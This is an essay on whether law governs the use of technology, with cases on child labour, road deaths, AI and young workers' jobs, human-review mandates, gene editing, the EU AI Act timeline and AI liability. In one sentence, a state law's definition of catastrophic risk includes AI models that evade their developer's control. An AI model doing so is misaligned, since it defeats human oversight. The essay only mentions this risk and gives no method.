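Clark Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) argues that the employment of young children in British textile mills was already declining before the Factory Act of 1833. The Act barred most mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children, and set up a small inspectorate. Nardinelli attributed the earlier decline to new machinery, which needed fewer young children, and to rising incomes, which made parents less dependent on their children's earnings. On his account, the Act worked like a tax on child labour and sped up the decline. The size of the earlier decline is uncertain because the evidence from before 1833 comes from scattered surveys. Even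 so, his argument is a serious problem for anyone who infers the law's effect from the fall in child labour after it.

Carolyn Moehling's *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999) has a better design, because American states adopted their laws at different times. Between 1880 and 1910, many states set a minimum age of 14 for work in manufacturing. If these laws worked, employment among 13-year-olds should have fallen relative to 14-year-olds, and by more in states that adopted a law than in states that didn't. This triple comparison removes the effects of anything that changed for all children in a state, such as rising wages, or for all 13-year-olds in the country. Moehling found that the age limits contributed little to the decline in child labour.

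This is close to an ideal test of whether rules govern use, and the result is evidence that they don't. The laws could still have reduced child labour by changing attitudes toward the employment of all children. In that case, 14-year-olds would have stopped working too, and Moehling's method would miss the effect. But this would be an effect of norms, and attitudes may just as well have changed first and produced the laws.

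More recent research found that the laws had larger effects, mostly in a later period. Adriana Lleras-Muney's *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?* (2002) studied Americans who turned 14 between 1915 and 1939. When a state required one more year of school, for example by raising the age at which a child could get a work permit, educational attainment rose by about 5%. There was no effect for Black children. Marco Manacorda (2006) used the 1920 census and found that when one child in a family reached the state's legal working age, the siblings became less likely to work and more likely to attend school. This could not have happened if employers had ignored the age limits.

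Enforcement is one plausible reason for the difference. A minimum age is easy to evade if a parent can claim that a child is older. By the 1920s, more states had work permits, and truancy officers gave authorities a second way to find children working illegally. Incomes were also higher, so fewer families had a strong reason to break the law.

India's experience suggests that income matters a great deal. In *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (2020), Prashant Bharadwaj, Leah Lakdawala and Nicholas Li studied the country's 1986 ban on child labour in certain industries. After the ban, children's wages fell relative to adults', and children became more likely to work. They favour the explanation that poor families needed a certain amount of money, so they sent more children to work when each child earned less.

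Together, these studies suggest that technology and income caused most of the long decline in child labour, and that laws had a smaller effect once states could enforce them and most families could afford to comply. That counts against the view that law is the main lever, at least for this problem. Laws may now be preventing child labour from returning in places where it would otherwise be profitable, but studies of the original decline can't measure this.

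### Road deaths

Rich countries have similar cars but very different numbers of road deaths. In 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 40,901 deaths in the United States, and the Department for Transport counted 1,624 in Great Britain. Dividing these by population and by traffic gives two quite different impressions of the gap:

| 2023 | United States | Great Britain | Ratio |
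| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 12.2 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Deaths per billion miles driven | 12.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Miles driven per person | 9,700 | 5,000 | 1.9 |

An American is five times as likely as a Briton to die on the road in a given year, but nearly half of this gap (on a logarithmic scale) is due to Americans driving almost twice as far. The death rate per mile is the better measure for judging driving rules, because the rate per person also reflects rules on housing, fuel tax and public transport, which affect how much people need to drive.

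Britain has required drivers to wear seat belts since 1983, whereas American states set their own rules and New Hampshire still has no requirement for adults. Speed cameras are common in Britain, and some American states prohibit them. But American vehicles are also heavier on average, more of them are pickup trucks, and more of the driving is on fast rural roads. The gap of 2.6 times is therefore an upper limit on what British rules might achieve in the United States, and the actual effect would probably be smaller.

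Changes within one country are more informative. In 1987, the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and most did. Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the higher limit raised average speeds by only a few per cent but the fatality rate by about 35%. The cars and roads were the same, and the effect came quickly. The estimated rise in fatalities seems large for such a small change in speed, though the fastest drivers may have sped up by more than the average.

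Governments can also act through what Lessig calls architecture. Since the late 1990s, Sweden has put steel cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, so a driver who drifts across the centre line hits a cable rather than an oncoming car. The barriers work whether or not drivers obey the speed limit.

The economist Sam Peltzman raised the best-known objection to safety rules in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Drivers may take more risks if their cars protect them better in a crash. Peltzman concluded that American safety standards had not reduced total road deaths, because an increase in pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars.

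In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used differences in belt use between US states to test whether wearing seat belts makes people drive more carelessly. They found no significant evidence that it does. They also found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use more than laws without that power. Some drivers probably take more risks in safer cars, but the effect doesn't seem large enough to cancel the benefit of seat belts.

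Road safety is therefore better evidence for the claim than child labour is, although technology also matters. Deaths per mile in the United States have fallen by more than three-quarters since the mid-1960s, partly because of better cars and emergency medicine. The law required some of the improvements in cars, and those count as law under the earlier test of who could have decided otherwise.

### Generative AI and young workers

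Some of the most detailed data on generative AI and employment come from two studies, one in the United States and one in Denmark. The studies weren't designed to compare national rules, and they don't work well for that purpose.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed groups.

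The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left or lost their jobs. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, or 9 after they adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. It isn't obvious whether to make this adjustment. Education might be a proxy for something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or it might be the reason AI affects these jobs, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

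The exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic. About 13 points of their later relative decline only reversed this boom, while another 17 took them below their 2018–2019 position. Records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude suggest that AI played some part. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, and didn't show the same pattern where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

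In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of jobs and earnings. They compared workplaces that encouraged the use of AI chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Encouragement had no detectable effect on total hours worked, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. They also found no detectable effect on earnings when they compared workers who use chatbots with workers who don't, and again ruled out effects larger than 2%. Chatbot users did earn more, but they already did before chatbots existed.

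| | United States | Denmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data run to | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Adopting and non-adopting workplaces or workers |
| Main result | 19% gap for ages 22–25 | No effect larger than 2% on hours or earnings |

The aggregate trends in the two countries are more alike than the last row suggests, which weakens the row as evidence that Danish institutions protected workers. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development and customer support. Overall, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of this, or about a quarter. They find these declines both at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at those that did not.

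The two results could both be right. Firms might have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had started to use it. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss this. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility, along with causes unrelated to AI, such as changes in the wider economy.

In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the US gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was only 2.2 percentage points for young workers between 2022 and 2024, and the 95% interval includes zero. In the ADP records, the gap for the same years was 13 points. The survey is probably more representative, because ADP's clients in this sample are mostly larger firms, but it is also less precise. By the survey's estimate, the United States did not look very different from Denmark at the end of 2024. AI systems have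 become much more capable since then, so the last 18 months of the American data partly concern a different technology.

Humlum and Vestergaard describe Danish hiring and firing costs as low and similar to American ones, so even a clean difference between the two countries would provide little evidence about job protection. Pay bargaining is a more promising subject because it varies within Denmark. Teachers have centralised collective agreements, while software developers and marketing staff negotiate individually. The effect of chatbots on earnings did not differ systematically between these groups. This is weak evidence about bargaining, however, because chatbots had not produced any measurable gain in earnings for the different systems to divide.

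SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found that hiring of young, AI-exposed workers has declined in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2022. If AI is the main cause, it has affected young workers similarly under rather different labour laws. If the cause is something else that these countries share, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, the similarity is not evidence of how institutions handle AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that interest rates explain little of the American gap, but their measure suits industries that produce goods better than it suits office work.

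As robots spread in Germany, firms cut back on hiring young people but kept their existing workers, which Dauth and colleagues partly attribute to the cost of dismissals. The American data complicate this explanation. American firms can dismiss people much more easily, yet reduced hiring has also hurt young workers in exposed jobs there. Firms may find it cheaper to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone who knows the job, whatever the law requires.

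## How law and custom limit where machines may be used

American firms that cut back on hiring young people were free to give the work to AI, but in many other jobs a rule requires a person, however capable the machine is. Will Rinehart, whose AEI article gave the Rhode Island checkout example, argues that such rules will determine how deeply AI transforms the economy. He was responding to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had imagined that justice would be fairer and more efficient if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart asks what use such a lawyer is if a human attorney has to file the motion.

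Rinehart's example is weaker than it looks, because people may represent themselves in American courts. Someone with an excellent AI could let it write the motion, then sign and file it herself. Companies generally can't, since they must appear through a licensed attorney. Rinehart's point about work in general is stronger. About a fifth of American jobs require formal certification, and licensing is only one of the ways the law reserves work for people.

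### Five kinds of rule applied to a mammogram

Rinehart sorts these rules into five kinds by what they reserve. In the United States, a mammogram, an X-ray for detecting breast cancer, comes under all five.

| What the rule settles | For a mammogram | In other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may act | Only a qualified physician may interpret the images | Only licensed surveyors may offer certain maps |
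| Who must be present | A qualified technologist takes the images | Most freight trains carry two crew members |
| Who decides | The physician gives the final assessment, even if software marked the suspicious areas | In some states, a doctor must approve an insurer's refusal to pay |
| Who controls the machine | The physician uses the software as an aid and can dismiss its marks | Two pilots sit in an airliner that flies mostly on autopilot |
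| Who bears responsibility | The patient can sue the physician or clinic over a missed tumour | Corporate officers certify financial filings |

Removing one of these rules would change little by itself. If Congress let software interpret mammograms, clinics would still need a technologist in the room, and someone would still be liable for missed tumours.

The rules also limit how much labour AI can save. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that in a trial there with about 106,000 women, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. The software scored each image for risk, and most images then went to one radiologist instead of two. As long as a person must read every image at least once, the saving can't exceed 50%, so the trial was close to the limit. In the United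 States, one physician usually reads each mammogram, so under the same requirement AI can't reduce the number of readings and can only make each one faster.

Regulators do make exceptions to rules that require a human. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker says it accepts liability for the software's errors. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. In medicine, then, these rules look more like a delay than a permanent barrier, because regulators can lift them one task at a time. Some legislatures, however, are adding restrictions. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You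 in California Without a Human*. Another new California law stops lawyers from fully handing over core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, as Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports.

### Drone maps and train crews

Rinehart cites a North Carolina case as evidence that courts support licensing against automation. Michael Jones founded a drone company in 2017 and advertised aerial maps, according to the district court decision posted online by the Institute for Justice (2023), whose lawyers represented Jones. He had no surveyor's licence, and the state licensing board told him to stop. State law defines surveying to include "mapping, assembling, and interpreting reliable scientific measurements" of the earth's features, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Photographer Fails in Appeal of Surveyor Licensing Law* (2024).

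Jones argued that the First Amendment protects his maps as speech. A federal appeals court rejected this in May 2024, holding that the law mainly regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, according to CLEAR's *North Carolina case on drone mapping license*. On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Suderman (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, notes that the Court had recently ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* that lower courts had been too lenient in reviewing a restriction on what professionals may say. Jones's petition for a rehearing was still pending in June, according to MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026). If courts treat more professional advice as speech, states may find it harder to stop an AI system from giving legal or medical advice than to stop it from filing a lawsuit or performing surgery.

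The drone case is weaker evidence for Rinehart than it first appears. The licence requirement kept out Jones, a newcomer whose cheap equipment let him compete with surveyors, but it did not bar the drone, since a licensed surveyor could have flown the same one and sold the same map. The appeals court accepted that the state has a substantial interest in accurate maps, but the requirement applied whether or not Jones's maps were accurate.

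Research on licensing supports both the view that it protects the public and the view that it shelters incumbents. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated that licensing reduced the combined benefit to workers and consumers by an average of 12% in occupations that some states license and others don't. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare*, found that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%. These results are compatible because states disagree most about licensing low-risk occupations, where it probably does the least good, whereas untrained midwives were dangerous.

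The evidence on train crews is thinner. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration required at least two crew members on most trains, with some exceptions. Rinehart observes that European countries have reduced crews to one. When the agency proposed a similar rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. American freight trains are often much longer than European ones, and a second person can help in an emergency, so the rule may still save lives. But its benefit to railway workers is much better established than its benefit to the public.

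A staffing rule like this preserves jobs in a way that a licence doesn't. Two people must ride on each train however good the automation becomes, whereas a single lawyer could sign filings that an AI prepared for hundreds of clients. The share of workers who need a licence is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs the law protects from AI.

### Dismissals in California and Hangzhou

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss an employee based solely on an automated system's output. If they rely *primarily* on such output, a person must corroborate the decision (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The employee receives a written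 notice and can ask for a description of their data.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. He objected that it burdened businesses "using even the most innocuous tools" and could stop them from using customer ratings to reward good work (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

The new law leaves room for superficial review. In *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), CDF Labor Law expects managers to examine personnel files, work product and witness interviews. But the law also lets reviewers use the data behind the software's output, so a manager who only rereads that data could arguably comply. An employer might also avoid most of the duties by claiming that the software was one of several factors.

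According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $75 an hour, an employer who thinks the chance of a penalty is below 30% would save money by skipping the review. The risk that the Labor Commissioner will order the employer to reinstate the worker is probably a better deterrent.

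SB 947 regulates how employers decide to dismiss someone, but it doesn't stop them from replacing people with AI. California's SB 951 doesn't stop them either, but from January 2027 it requires employers to disclose in the official notice when automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff. They must also name the jobs and the type of technology involved.

Chinese courts and arbitrators have gone further. A Hangzhou technology company hired a man surnamed Zhou in November 2022 to check the output of language models for 25,000 yuan a month. When AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026),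 the city's intermediate court held that this typically means events such as a relocation or merger, and that the company's grounds did not qualify. It also considered the 40% pay cut unreasonable. In an earlier Beijing case involving a map data collector, an arbitration panel reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and was shifting the risk onto its employee.

Fortune (2026) reports a more sweeping statement by the Hangzhou court, that companies can't unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress. The word "unilaterally" matters because, as Thubron points out in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers*, employers can still reorganise around AI if they negotiate, retrain people and offer reasonable alternatives. Zhou's remedy was an award of over 260,000 yuan (Wang, 2026), presumably on top of the 311,695 yuan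 the company first offered, since Zhou was claiming additional compensation.

The ruling therefore makes it more expensive to replace an employee but doesn't limit what AI may do. Because the added cost applies only to existing employees, some companies may hire fewer people, as German manufacturers did when robots spread.

### The Hollywood writers' contract

Unions can negotiate their own limits, and SB 947 lets them replace its terms with a collective agreement that meets certain conditions. The best-known agreement on AI is the one the Writers Guild of America (WGA) made with the major studios in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. Members approved it with 99% of the vote (Michigan Public, 2023).

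Under the contract, AI output is not literary material and a machine can't be a credited writer, but AI scripts aren't banned. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for a first draft, so without this clause a studio could generate a poor script in minutes and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. With the clause, the writer gets the same pay and credit as if the AI draft did not exist, which removes most of the saving. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they hand over came from it. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

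The WGA's new contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the WGA, it keeps all the 2023 protections and requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, which is much weaker than a right to payment or a veto.

This is a private agreement, and it differs from custom because arbitrators can enforce it. It also depends on American labour law, which protects the right to strike. Its terms may suit the industry better than a statute would, because the people who negotiated them knew how studios pay for scripts. But they bind only the companies that sign, and they work because studios still want human writers for most projects. If AI could write a script that needed no rewriting, which could happen within four years, a rule about what to pay the rewriter would protect nobody.

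### The norm against heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on. By 2015, a technique called CRISPR had made editing much easier. That year, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to produce such children until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus, but they had no power to enforce this.

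In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously for violating the norm against such experiments, and his university dismissed him. But several American researchers had known about his plans and could have stopped him, and the norm was too weak to make them speak up.

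In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China's 2003 rules against the procedure carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine without a licence, an offence that falls under Rinehart's category of who may act. In 2021, China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself.

Many other countries had already turned the norm into law. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable genome editing, some with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used budget bills since 2015 to stop the FDA from considering trial applications. By the third international summit, in March 2023, no other scientist had publicly claimed to have produced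 an edited baby, and the organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

The norm against editing embryos is some of the best evidence that a society can leave an available technology unused, but it has been fairly easy to follow. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead, so few people lose much by obeying it. In 2025, start-ups including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive announced plans to research embryo editing, which may make the norm harder to maintain. A custom against using AI at work would be harder to maintain from the start, because AI would offer savings every day and rivals may take them.

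### When a human check is worth its cost

The main objection to rules that require a human in certain roles is that people pay for labour that adds little, or go without a service that a machine could provide. Someone who can't afford a lawyer gains nothing from a rule that only lawyers may give legal help. Defenders reply that a person can catch errors, explain a decision to those it affects and answer for it in court. This reply is weaker if the person doesn't actually review the machine's work.

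People who are required to approve a machine's decisions often don't review them. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used an automated system to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. By ProPublica's figures, the reviews took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, while five minutes on each request would have taken 25,000 hours. An insurer that needs only a doctor's signature has a strong incentive to choose the quicker, cheaper review.

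Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws over the past year requiring human involvement in insurance coverage or payment decisions. Some states try to stop reviewers from approving decisions without examining them. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review certain denials individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Regulators can check how long a review took more easily than how much thought went into it.

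Careful reviewers also defer to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The EU AI Act calls for human overseers of high-risk systems to be aware of this tendency, but awareness is probably not enough.

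Even an attentive human reviewer can add more mistakes than they remove once an AI system is accurate enough. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 4% of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the 400 errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions removes 200 mistakes and adds 96. If a better system gets only 1% wrong, the same reviewer removes 50 mistakes and adds 99. Review by this person stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 2%. A law requiring such review, written for the older system, would then increase the number of mistakes.

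Some mistakes often do more harm than others, and this calculation leaves that out. A patient may die if an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for cancer treatment, whereas the insurer loses some money if a reviewer reverses a justified refusal. That is a good reason to require human review of denials and leave approvals to the machine. It is also a reason to have a human check before an employer dismisses someone, since losing a job unfairly usually harms a worker more than keeping a poor employee for another month harms the firm.

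Where accuracy is the only aim, testing the system's error rate and making its owner pay for mistakes, as the maker of IDx-DR says it will do, would be better than requiring human review. Human review would then be used only where it improved results enough to justify its cost. But review can serve aims other than accuracy. A worker facing dismissal may reasonably want to tell their side to someone with the authority to change the decision, even if the software is right more often than the manager.

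## Whether law can change fast enough

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. For example, a rule that requires human review of AI decisions can become harmful as the systems improve. By the time legislators amend it, engineers may have changed the technology again.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would solve the pacing problem but not this one, because it still wouldn't know what to write. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, so he advised choosing options that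 are easy to reverse if they turn out badly.

Law can be slow to change even when the danger is known. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after American companies began selling it, but the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. For decades, the companies that profited from it paid for much of the research on its safety.

Slowing AI development would also narrow the gap, but the proposals discussed here try to make law adapt faster or need less updating.

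### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act covers most uses of AI. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants.

| Event | Date | Months since proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 51 |
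| Duties for most high-risk uses begin | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for AI in products with existing EU safety rules begin | August 2028 | 87 |

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and they took effect more than two years before the duties for high-risk systems will.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the last two dates in the table, which were originally August 2026 and August 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission's main reason was that technical standards weren't ready. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies want a standard for measuring it.

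The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which came six days before the first deadline it moved. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The EU can therefore legislate on AI in months when the change is narrow and enough governments want it. Most of the delay in the high-risk rules came from negotiating a broad law and then working out its technical details.

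METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, is at least 16 hours. This is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, less time than the EU needed to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

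METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it made a correction that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Its tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate.

Even a perfect measure of task length would be a poor guide to how much the law must change. A chatbot can damage someone's reputation in one sentence, so the systems of 2023 already raised questions about defamation. Contract law, by contrast, may need no change when an AI system goes from one-hour programming tasks to ten-hour ones. The legal question is whether a system can do something that lawmakers assumed only a person could do, or didn't consider at all. A better measure of the pacing problem would count the provisions that stop working as intended. The draft AI Act had one large gap of this kind, its lack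 of rules on general-purpose models, and legislators filled it before the Act passed. One gap is less alarming than a 270-fold increase, though it can still be serious.

### The case for relying on general law

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the law rarely needs to keep up with new technology, because the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, can already deal with most of the harm it causes. He thinks early statutes tend to protect established companies, discourage experiments and go out of date.

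Dickinson's argument depends on a distinction between standards and rules. Under a standard such as "take reasonable care," a judge or jury decides what was reasonable given the technology of the time, so nobody needs to rewrite the standard when technology changes. A rule such as "no one under 18 may operate an elevator faster than 200 feet per minute" is easier to follow but tied to a particular machine. Many American states had that rule. He also cites a New York law that barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and a Minnesota law that required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Courts handled elevator accidents under the ordinary law of negligence.

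Dickinson's main AI example is defamation. ChatGPT produced a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. American defamation law doesn't require a human author. In 1983, a Georgia court held that a phone company could be liable for misprinting a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI company could be liable if its model's design was defective, or if it learned of a false statement and kept publishing it. Dickinson makes a similar case for self-driving cars, where manufacturers would be liable for defects and drivers for careless use.

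The courts have since tested the defamation argument. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023 over ChatGPT output that falsely accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the user who received the output had good reason to doubt it. The judge needed no new statute to decide the case, but it took 23 months, and the ruling does not bind courts in other states.

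Case law can also fall behind technology. In an 1895 case that Dickinson cites as evidence of public fear of elevators, a Wisconsin court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. That doctrine made little sense once people routinely used machines they hadn't bought from the maker. New York's highest court abandoned it in 1916, in a case over a car with a defective wheel, and courts in other states took longer. Judges can change such a doctrine only when a suitable case reaches them, and even then they may feel bound by earlier decisions.

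The elevator statutes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Some look foolish now, but others required safety clutches and automatic doors. To find out whether the statutes did more harm than good, we would need to compare accidents in places with and without them. Dickinson says he worries less about unwise safety standards than about large companies influencing new statutes and the rules then being hard to update.

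There is some evidence for this. Mississippi requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Dickinson notes that two small competitors to the major platforms had trouble with the law. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. The AI statutes that states passed in 2025 and 2026 are less clear evidence. Illinois' SB 315 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is unlikely to drive out start-ups. But companies did influence it. According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic and others. They also delayed its start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens can't sue under it.

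### When compensation comes too late

Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, but the prospect of paying damages can still discourage a company from being careless in the first place. This works only if the company could pay and victims could prove what caused their injuries.

Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth $500 million to society in expectation. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the measure is worth only $50 million to the developer, who won't pay for it. The developer would need at least $40 billion at risk for the threat of a lawsuit to make the measure worth buying. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that, but smaller ones may soon have comparable systems.

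Assets are no help if the harm is irreversible. A court can order a newspaper to pay a man whose reputation it damaged, but it can't compensate people killed by a pandemic. A large enough catastrophe may also leave no functioning court to sue in.

Courts can sometimes issue an order before harm happens. To get one, a plaintiff usually has to show that serious harm is likely and imminent, which is hard for an outsider who doesn't know what a company is testing. Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance, so that victims can collect and insurers have a reason to check safety. But this would require a new statute, and insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

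Dickinson's argument is therefore persuasive for harms that are fairly small, traceable to a defendant and possible to compensate. It works badly for the harms that recent state laws target. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control.

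Statutes can also help the common law by producing evidence. If developers have to publish their safety practices, an injured person can point to a promise the company broke. But statutes can take remedies away. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published certain safety documents. An ordinary negligence claim over the worst accidents would then fail.

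### Private regulators and what the states enacted

A second answer is to let private firms do more of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. Officials would need to update the required outcomes only occasionally, while the private regulators changed the detailed rules as the technology changed.

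California came close to trying a voluntary version. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's 2025 text would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that no longer met their requirements. In return, the developer of a certified model, if sued over injury or property damage, would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. The plaintiff could have rebutted that presumption, but it would still have been valuable to developers.

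The legislature removed both provisions. A later draft would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but that isn't in the final law either. The law Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, is much narrower. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop, by January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway, so this provision gives developers little new reason to pay for one.

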